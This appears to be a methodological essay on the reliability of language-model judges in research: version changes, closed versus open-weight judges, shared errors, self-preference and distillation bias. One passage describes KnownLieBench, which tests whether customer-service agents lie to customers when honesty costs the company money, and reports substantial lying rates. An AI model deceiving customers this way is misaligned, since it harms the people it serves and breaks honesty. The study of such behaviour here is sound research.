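Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested what happens when researchers replace the judge but keep the answers and prompts the same. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). Three of the four datasets asked the judge which of two answers was better, and on these the team tested each change from one size or release to the next.

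Going from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one deliberately tricky dataset. But accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive MiniMax releases, and none of the nine tests was statistically significant. On this evidence, a routine update needn't make a judge noticeably better or worse, although the study tested no judge from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

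However, two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still code many items differently. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's significance test, which compares the number of items that only the older judge got right with the number that only the newer one did. If an update corrects 30 verdicts and makes 30 correct ones wrong, the test will show no difference in accuracy, although 60 verdicts have changed.

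A comparison of companies depends on whose answers the judge gets wrong. The original flattery judge made four false alarms on A's answers and ten on B's. Suppose its replacement makes ten on A's and four on B's, with everything else unchanged. The pooled kappa is still 0.74, but the judge now reports a flattery rate of 28% for A and 22% for B, reversing the six-point gap. The old kappa doesn't measure the new judge's errors, and even an identical pooled kappa for the new judge wouldn't show that the two judges are interchangeable.

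The human codes remain usable when the judge changes, because they describe only the answers. If the provider retires the old judge, the new one has to code the same 200 answers, and the researchers have to recalculate its sensitivity and specificity separately for A and B. No one needs to code those answers by hand again, but if the team uses them to rewrite the prompt for the new judge, it needs new human-coded answers for the test.

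To add a third company's model, C, the researchers also need human codes for a sample of C's answers. The new judge must also recode all 4,000 answers from A and B, or C's rate will come from a different judge than A's and B's. This problem will arise for MÖVE in January, since Dalerci and colleagues keep adding results. For faithfulness to a source text, GPT-4o mini gave 200 test items an average score of 0.823, while Mistral Large 3 gave the same items an average of 0.898. If the team switched to a judge that scores as generously as Mistral and used it only for new models, those models would have an advantage of about 0.075 on that measure over the 39 already in the benchmark.

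Studies of change over time also need the old answers, so that a new judge can recode them. Suppose the old judge found a six-point gap between A and B in 2026, and a new judge finds a four-point gap in answers from 2027. If the new judge finds only a one-point gap when it recodes the 2026 answers, its results show the gap growing by three points, even though the original figures suggest it shrank. This assumes that the new judge's errors are similar on both years' answers, which another human check could test. The best time to run both judges on the same answers is before the old one shuts down.

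Teams should store the judge's full replies, not only the final codes. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But whenever the software couldn't parse a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A. Because the team hadn't saved the replies, they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from debate. They can still repeat the experiment as long as the models remain available.

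### What outsiders can't inspect

A judge model can return the same code whether "yes" was barely more probable than "no" or almost certain. The underlying probabilities would show which answers are borderline and how far a rate depends on the judge's threshold, but many closed services don't provide them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded by token probabilities, but GPT-5 had to grade by its written answers because its probabilities weren't available. Anthropic lowered Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 on one measure to bring the two graders into line. A team with only Claude's written verdicts couldn't have made that adjustment.

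Asking the judge how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model has no direct access to its own output probabilities, so the confidence it reports may not match them.

Outsiders also can't see the judge's training data. If it included many answers from model A, or if A's makers trained A on the judge's answers, A's style might be unusually familiar to the judge. Open weights don't reveal the training data either, but they let researchers measure how familiar a model's answers are to the judge, as Awuni and colleagues did.

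These limits matter more when the judge's maker also sells one of the compared models. The company decides how to train the judge and when to replace it, and gains if its own model scores well. Even if the company does nothing improper, an ordinary training decision could make the judge more lenient towards the company's own models, and readers can't check whether that happened.

Anthropic, which made the judge, also ran the political test. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic's two Claude models scored 95% for even-handedness, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) but ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). A company that wanted to rig the test would probably have put itself first, but the ranking doesn't rule out a bias that raised Claude's score by too little to put it first.

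Anthropic's use of other judges is better evidence. Sonnet and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness codes, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. However, the 92% is a raw figure for all the compared models together, and the two judges' results differed most for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. That may well be right, but Llama's score still depended more on the choice of judge than the others did.

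### The case against proprietary models in research

Objections to using closed models in research date back almost to ChatGPT's release. Willison's *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* quotes a 2023 argument by Anna Rogers and others that researchers can't meaningfully study closed models and shouldn't have to compare their own work with them. ACL Rolling Review, a major reviewing system for language research, now tells reviewers not to demand such comparisons.

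*Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* (Palmer, Smith and Spirling, 2024) argues that researchers who choose a closed model should have to justify that choice. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, Spirling objects that outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on and that companies can change that data or their business model at any time. Spirling wants researchers to build open models together, although such projects have less money. *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) weighs the merits and limits of closed models for social science. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to psychology and calls for standard reporting and a preference for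 open models.

There is good reason to use a closed judge where it has proved more accurate on the task in question, because a judge that anyone can rerun is little use if it keeps making the same mistakes. The closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did best in Omar and colleagues' tests. Reputation alone is a weak reason to choose a closed judge, since a team that already has human codes can test an open-weight judge on them at little extra cost.

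Another reply is that other researchers don't need the judge to check a study. If the team publishes the answers with all the codes, anyone can recalculate the rates, look for errors that mainly affect one company's models, or have people code more of the answers. Those are most of the checks a sceptical reader would want to run on a finished comparison. But the published data don't let anyone test how the judge would have responded to a different prompt, or extend the study to new models with the same judge.

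Human coders can't be rerun either, but social scientists show that a second coder with the same codebook assigns much the same codes, so the result doesn't depend on one person. A study whose only evidence is the agreement between its human coders and one closed judge hasn't shown that another judge would find the same difference between the models being compared.

How much losing a judge matters also depends on the claim it supports. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model enough to show that something exists or to produce candidates that people can verify. If the flattery judge only searched for examples and humans confirmed each one, the examples would still be good evidence after the judge became unavailable. For evaluating or comparing models, they would accept closed models only if companies let users choose an exact version, kept it available for a reasonable period and gave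 credible assurances that it hadn't changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all of this.

Their analysis concerns the models being studied, whereas a judge is an instrument for studying them. Researchers who compare commercial products have to study closed models, but they can choose what to measure them with. They also don't need to know which part of a closed service produced a code, as long as the whole service codes accurately and doesn't change. Hidden components are therefore less of a problem for coding than for research into how models work, but version changes are just as serious.

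## What a second judge with open weights adds

To avoid relying on one closed judge, a team can have a second model code the same answers independently with the same codebook. A second judge from a different developer can expose a bias peculiar to the first. If its weights are open, other researchers can download it and repeat the coding years later.

A second judge can help reveal the first judge's bias or remain available to outsiders, but it doesn't necessarily do both. A rival company's closed model can show that the first judge is unusually harsh on one of the compared models, but outsiders lose access when the rival retires it. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B will remain available after OpenAI retires GPT-5, but it is a poor check on GPT-5's bias towards OpenAI's models because Pombal and colleagues found signs of the same bias in both.

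### Six models and three closed judges

Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness used a second judge from another company, but none with open weights. Six models answered 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for similar help from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided whether one answer was better or both were similarly helpful, and only "similarly helpful" counted as even-handed.

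Anthropic then had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 recode each model's answers to 250 of the prompts. The kappas come from Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation published with the code.

| Judges | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Correlation between the models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.76 | above 0.99 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.86 |

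The raw figures are only two points apart, but the kappas differ much more because most pairs were even-handed, so two judges would often agree by chance. The published figures imply that about 80% of the "not even-handed" codes from Sonnet and Opus matched, compared with about 60% of those from Sonnet and GPT-5. Sonnet and Opus may agree more closely partly because they belong to the same family. The gap may also be partly because GPT-5 graded with written answers instead of token probabilities.

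Anthropic compares these results with a similar evaluation in which human graders agreed 85% of the time, and considers this a better benchmark than kappa because the categories were so unbalanced. The comparison is unconvincing because the humans coded different answers. Raw agreement depends on how common each category is, and 85% agreement between people who used two codes equally often would give a kappa of 0.70, well above 0.55. The 85% also measures how often humans agreed with one another, not whether they would have agreed with Claude.

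### Did the result depend on the judge?

Anthropic concluded that the results "were not strongly dependent on which model was used as the grader". The correlations give this some support, but they are an insensitive test because they compare only six models, four of which scored almost the same, far above Llama 4. If another judge reversed the order of those four and changed nothing else, the correlation would still be 0.99, so a fall to 0.86 requires a larger disagreement.

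The two judges disagreed most over Llama 4. Their overall agreement of 92% is compatible with a large disagreement on one model, since 8% of the 1,500 pairs is 120. If there were 20 disagreements on each model, in both directions, they would hardly affect the scores. But if 60 were on Llama 4, all in the same direction, they would change its score by 24 points. Agreement figures for each compared model would show which case is closer to the truth.

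When Anthropic examined the Llama 4 disagreements by hand, it found that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 to differences in substance and presentation. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one argued in more depth or with better evidence. Under the codebook, judges should consider evidence and persuasiveness, so Claude's stricter reading has some support. But if the codebook doesn't define how large a difference is too large, two careful human coders could also disagree.

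Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable for the broad pattern but too strong for the size of Llama 4's deficit. The recoding also can't settle the order of the top four models, which Anthropic treats as similar. The three judges, Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5, were all among the six models compared, so they could have favoured their own answers. An open-weight judge from a company with no model in the comparison would have avoided this problem, and other researchers could still run it once the three closed judges are no longer available.

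### Are open-weight judges good enough?

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models' judgements with human annotations on 20 datasets. On the datasets with categories, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B both had a low average kappa of 0.28, but agreement varied widely between tasks. On one dataset for judging which answer followed an instruction, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 and Llama's was 0.80, while both had negative kappas on three sets of conversation safety ratings. The researchers advised validating any judge on each new task.

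More recent results are mixed. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested one closed and two open-weight judges on a task close to coding models' behaviour. Four models answered 16 messages that described delusions or hallucinations in the first person. Two people coded every answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it validated the delusion, and settled their disagreements to produce a consensus. None of the judges had written any of the answers.

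The closed judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, and the open-weight Qwen and Kimi K2 had kappas of 0.68 and 0.56. The two humans had a kappa of 0.80 with each other before they discussed their disagreements. Each would have had a higher kappa with the consensus, so comparing Gemini's 0.75 with that 0.80 understates the gap between Gemini and a human coder.

A team that needed the most accurate judge would choose Gemini here, but Qwen would still be a useful second judge. The difference between them is uncertain because all 448 codes come from answers to only 16 messages. Agreement with the consensus depended more on the criterion than on the judge. The majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.97 on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion.

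### A minimum standard for judges

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) requires a minimum level of agreement between its judges and human coders. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, tests whether customer-service agents lie when honesty would cost the company money. An agent first has to show that it knows what the customer is entitled to, so that ignorance doesn't count as deception. Two people coded 60 dialogues, half for developing the judge's prompt and half for testing it. A judge qualified if its kappa was at least 0.70 on each half and humans rejected at most 15% of its "lie" codes.

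The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which each alternative judge recoded dialogues from three open-weight agents. The column shows the average difference, in percentage points, between that judge's deception rates and GPT-5.1's.

| Judge | Kappa, development half | Kappa, test half | Kappa, both halves | Qualified? | Average change in deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
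| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | Yes | (reference) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | Yes | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.81 | No | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.77 | No | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.72 | No | 4.6 |

DeepSeek, the only open-weight candidate, failed the minimum standard on the development half, but this is weak evidence against it. With 30 dialogues and codes split about evenly, a kappa of 0.60 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed too, although its kappa over both halves was almost the same as GPT-5.1's. Humans accepted all of DeepSeek's "lie" codes, so its errors were all missed lies. A minimum standard is a good idea, but it needs more than 30 items per set to distinguish poor judges from good ones that failed by chance.

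Qualifying also didn't predict which judge would reproduce GPT-5.1's deception rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified with the highest kappa, but its rates differed most from GPT-5.1's on average, partly because the software counted its malformed outputs as "no lie". Without those cases the difference was 5.4 points, still more than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not qualified. Qualifying was a better predictor of agreement on other measures. GPT-5.4 mini's estimates of how often customers detected a lie differed from GPT-5.1's by 27 points on average.

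Every judge's labels showed that agents lied more when told to than when they only had an incentive. This difference was easy to detect because the rates were about 63% and 22%. In individual conditions, changing the judge moved a deception rate by up to 20 percentage points, enough to change the ranking of agents with similar rates.

The paper identifies its GPT-5.1 judge by a dated version but calls the DeepSeek judge "deepseek-chat", which is a name in DeepSeek's online service and not a particular set of weights. Open weights help other researchers only if the team records exactly which weights it used, along with the numerical precision and settings.

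### An open-weight model as the main coder

In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) reversed the usual order, using an open-weight model as the main coder and a closed one as the check. They studied posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, to learn when agents write about themselves as a group with shared interests. Qwen3.5-397B coded 1,706 posts, with a fixed random seed and random token sampling turned off. Claude Sonnet then recoded 100 of the posts, half of which Qwen had coded as making a strong claim to group identity.

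Qwen's coding is unusually repeatable because its weights are open, but not everyone can afford the hardware, since the weights alone take up about 800 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Repeating the coding also wouldn't show whether Qwen or Claude had read the posts correctly, and the two often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.72 on whether a post referred to AI agents as a group but only 0.37 on the main outcome, the strong claim. Claude confirmed 19 of the 50 strong claims Qwen found and added none.

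The sample is too small to confirm that Claude is a stricter version of Qwen, as it appears to be. Claude found no strong claims in the 47 posts it checked that Qwen had coded as no, but it could still find them in up to about 6% of all such posts. In the posts used for the main analysis, 6% could amount to as many strong claims as Qwen found in total.

Cha and Kim argue that differences between types of post are more stable than the rates themselves. In the recoded sample, both models coded strong claims more often in posts about legal and governance events than in posts about no event. But the odds ratio was 5.9 with Qwen's codes and 3.0 with Claude's, and only Qwen's was statistically significant. No human coded any of the posts, and Cha and Kim call this comparison "a consistency check, not a validity check".

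### Nine judges and about two votes

The case for a second judge depends on different models making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven developers. Five had open weights, including models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had answers from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

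Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors went together, using a correlation called phi that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with an average phi of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 votes. Adding a typical second judge to the first brings the total from 1 to about 1.4.

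Pairs of judges from different developers were only slightly less correlated (average phi 0.39) than the two pairs from the same family (0.44), and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a phi of 0.60, so together they count as about 1.25 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, but the human majority disagreed with 29 of those answers (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected about 0.02%. The majority may have been wrong on some of the 29, since the sample included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. On the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes,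 and on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, they were worth 2.0.

In the same study, two open-weight judges, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick, had the lowest error rates of the nine on the main dataset, at 28% and 30%, compared with 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for GPT-4o. Claude was the most accurate on another dataset. Together with the psychosis results, this suggests that closed models have no general lead large enough to justify choosing one without testing it first.

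### Shared errors in a coding study

Shared errors also occur when judges assign categories. *KoAGE* compared how two closed judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol, and a human expert classified the way 300 Korean words were formed, for example by blending two words or by abbreviation. The judges' kappa with each other was 0.85, but their kappa with the human was 0.74 for Claude and 0.73 for GPT.

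Claude and GPT mostly differed from the human on the same words. Claude differed from the human on about 59 words and GPT on about 61, but the judges differed from each other on only 33, so there must be at least 43 words on which both differed from the human. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 12. Most of the confusion was between blends and abbreviations, so the judges may have distinguished the two in the same way as each other but differently from the human. Only one person coded the words, so the human may also have been wrong on some of them.

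A team with a human check can do this calculation for its own judges. In the flattery study, the first judge made 18 errors in 200 answers. If a second judge also made 18 and the errors were unrelated, they would share one or two errors. With Kohli's average phi, they would share about eight. If the actual number of shared errors is closer to eight, agreement between the judges on the other 3,800 answers deserves less weight.

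How much shared errors distort the comparison of A and B depends mostly on which model's answers they affect. If both judges count compliments that precede a correction, both will report the false six-point gap, and their agreement will make the gap look more reliable.

### Judges and models trained on one another's answers

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, is an Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1. Few model names include this information, and most developers don't disclose their training data. An open-weight judge from a new developer may therefore have been trained on the outputs of the closed judge it is supposed to check.

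Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, showed that this kind of training can bias a judge's verdicts. They trained copies of two small open-weight models, from Mistral and Alibaba, on 30,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three larger models then judged which of the resulting "students" gave better answers. For each student, Li and colleagues' score works out as

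(win rate from its own teacher − win rate from the other teacher) / (sum of the two win rates)

and they averaged this over the two students being compared. A score of 23.6% could mean that a student wins 62% of the time when its teacher judges and 38% when the rival's teacher does. Comparing verdicts on the same answers removes differences in quality between the students.

Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the answers used for training, using Mistral models trained on the output of GPT-4o and Gemini.

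| Who wrote the student's training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as strong after a second generation of training, but it wasn't universal. Between students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with one base model and 1.7% with the other, so every large score involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, or Gemini's judging may have been unusual.

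The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, so hiding the models' names wouldn't remove the bias. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Doing the same in the flattery study would be risky, because it could remove the flattery.

These results mean that a second judge from a company with no model in the comparison may still favour a compared model that learned from its answers. Li and colleagues' experiments don't show whether a distilled judge also codes like its teacher, because their student models wrote answers and never judged any. But such similarity seems likely enough that researchers should look for errors the two judges share, instead of relying on the judges having different developers.

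Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Chain-of-Models*. They measured how similarly nine models responded to the same prompts and found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models were about as close to OpenAI's GPT-4o models as models from the same family are to each other. They used only five prompts, so the result is only suggestive.

### What each outcome allows researchers to claim

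Suppose a second judge has coded all 4,000 flattery answers and humans have coded a random sample from each model. The relevant comparison is between their estimates of the gap between A and B. Two judges' codes can match on 92% of answers and still give different gaps, or give the same gap despite differing on many answers.

| | Human codes support a judge's gap | Human codes support neither judge's gap |
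|---|---|---|
| Judges find the same gap | The models differ by about that much under this codebook | The judges probably share an error, so the human codes should determine the published gap |
| Judges find different gaps | Use the judge that the humans support, and publish the other's result beside it | Neither judge can measure this behaviour well enough, so publish only the human-coded result or revise the codebook |

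If the judges and the human coders all find the same gap, it is unlikely to come from one judge favouring models from its own family. The conclusion can still be wrong if they all share a mistake, such as the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.

Kohli's results are a reason not to trust two judges over the human coders just because the judges agree with each other. When both judges disagree with the humans, researchers should first recheck the human codes, especially if they come from one person, as in *KoAGE*. If the recheck confirms the codes, both judges are wrong, and their agreement doesn't make them more reliable.

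If the judges disagree and the human coders side with one of them, the other may have misread the codebook, or it may have followed a different reading that the codebook allows, so the disagreement may still tell readers something about the category. With Llama 4, for example, human codes might have supported Claude's stricter reading of even-handedness, but readers would still want to know that a more lenient reading narrows the gap.

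When the human coders support neither judge, adding more judges won't help. The team can still report the gap in the human-coded sample, with its wide margin of error.

The human check is often too small to show which outcome has occurred. With 100 answers per model, the margin of error on the gap the human coders found is about 11 points. Comparing the judge's and the humans' codes on the same answers is a little more precise. The first flattery judge overstated the gap by six points, give or take about eight. Since that range includes zero, a team with these results can claim only that the check was inconclusive.

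### Recoding a sample or everything

Anthropic had its additional judges recode 250 prompts per model, which is enough to find a large disagreement but not a small one. Suppose two judges each measure the gap between two models. If the judges disagree on 8% of the answers, the difference between their measurements has a margin of error of about five points with 250 answers per model, and less than two points with 2,000. The top four models in the political test were within three points of one another, so the smaller sample couldn't show whether the choice of judge affected their order.

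Having the second judge code every answer costs a few cents or less per answer, usually far less than more human coding. It also produces a complete second set of codes, which outsiders can regenerate if the weights are open, and shows where the judges disagree. Human coders can check those disagreements first, but they also need to code some of the answers on which the judges agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss every error the judges share.

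### Majority votes

A majority vote combines the codes from three or more judges into one code per answer. In Reese and colleagues' study, the vote of Gemini, Qwen and Kimi had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for Gemini alone. Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the main dataset, and its best judge was right on 71.8%. On the other two datasets of the same kind, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

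The argument for voting is that a team often doesn't know which judge is best. Reese and colleagues' judges had an average kappa of 0.66, and Kohli's had an average accuracy of about 67.5% on the main dataset, so the vote was clearly better than a judge picked at random. But a team with a proper human check already has the human codes it needs to find the best judge.

A vote can also hide the disagreement that the second judge was added to reveal. If two of three judges share a bias towards A, the combined code will have that bias too, and the results won't show that the third judge disagreed. Researchers who use a vote should therefore publish each judge's codes and the gap each one finds.

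### Swapping judges

In *KoAGE*, GPT-5.6 luna graded the Claude models' definitions of new Korean words, and Claude Opus 5 graded the other models' definitions. The team had both judges grade 300 of Claude Sonnet 5's definitions, and they agreed on about 80%. They mostly disagreed about whether a definition was exactly or only partly right. The published score is the share of definitions graded exactly right, so if one judge is stricter about this distinction, it directly affects the comparison between Claude and the other models.

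The team used a second judge to check for self-preference in judging freshly coined words. On 462 words coined by Claude models, Opus was four points more generous than GPT-5.6. This could reflect family preference or general leniency, and telling them apart requires the same comparison on words coined by other companies' models. A team that has both judges code every answer gets this comparison automatically, and can still leave each judge's own family out of the main results.

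### Why the second judge shouldn't see the first one's verdict

Another design, which looks cheaper, has the second model review and correct the first judge's reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B as the first judge, on questions containing misleading cues such as a claim that experts favoured a wrong answer. With that cue, Qwen alone was right 66.5% of the time, and review by GPT-4o raised this to 82.8%. A pairing within the Qwen family reached 74.0%, but its first judge was a much smaller model, so the two pairings are not directly comparable.

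Good judges were not always good reviewers. Kimi K2.5 answered 82.0% of the same questions correctly by itself but only 50.0% after reading Qwen's reasoning. Copying Qwen's answers would have given 66.5%, so deference can't fully explain the drop, and a technical fault may have contributed. GPT-4o, the best reviewer for the expert cue, slightly lowered accuracy when the cue was the user's own opinion, while GLM-5 raised it from 65.5% to 89.0%.

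Review may improve the final codes when a team has tested that pair of models on that task. But a reviewer that has read the first verdict can't provide independent evidence about it, which is also why human coders shouldn't see the judge's codes.
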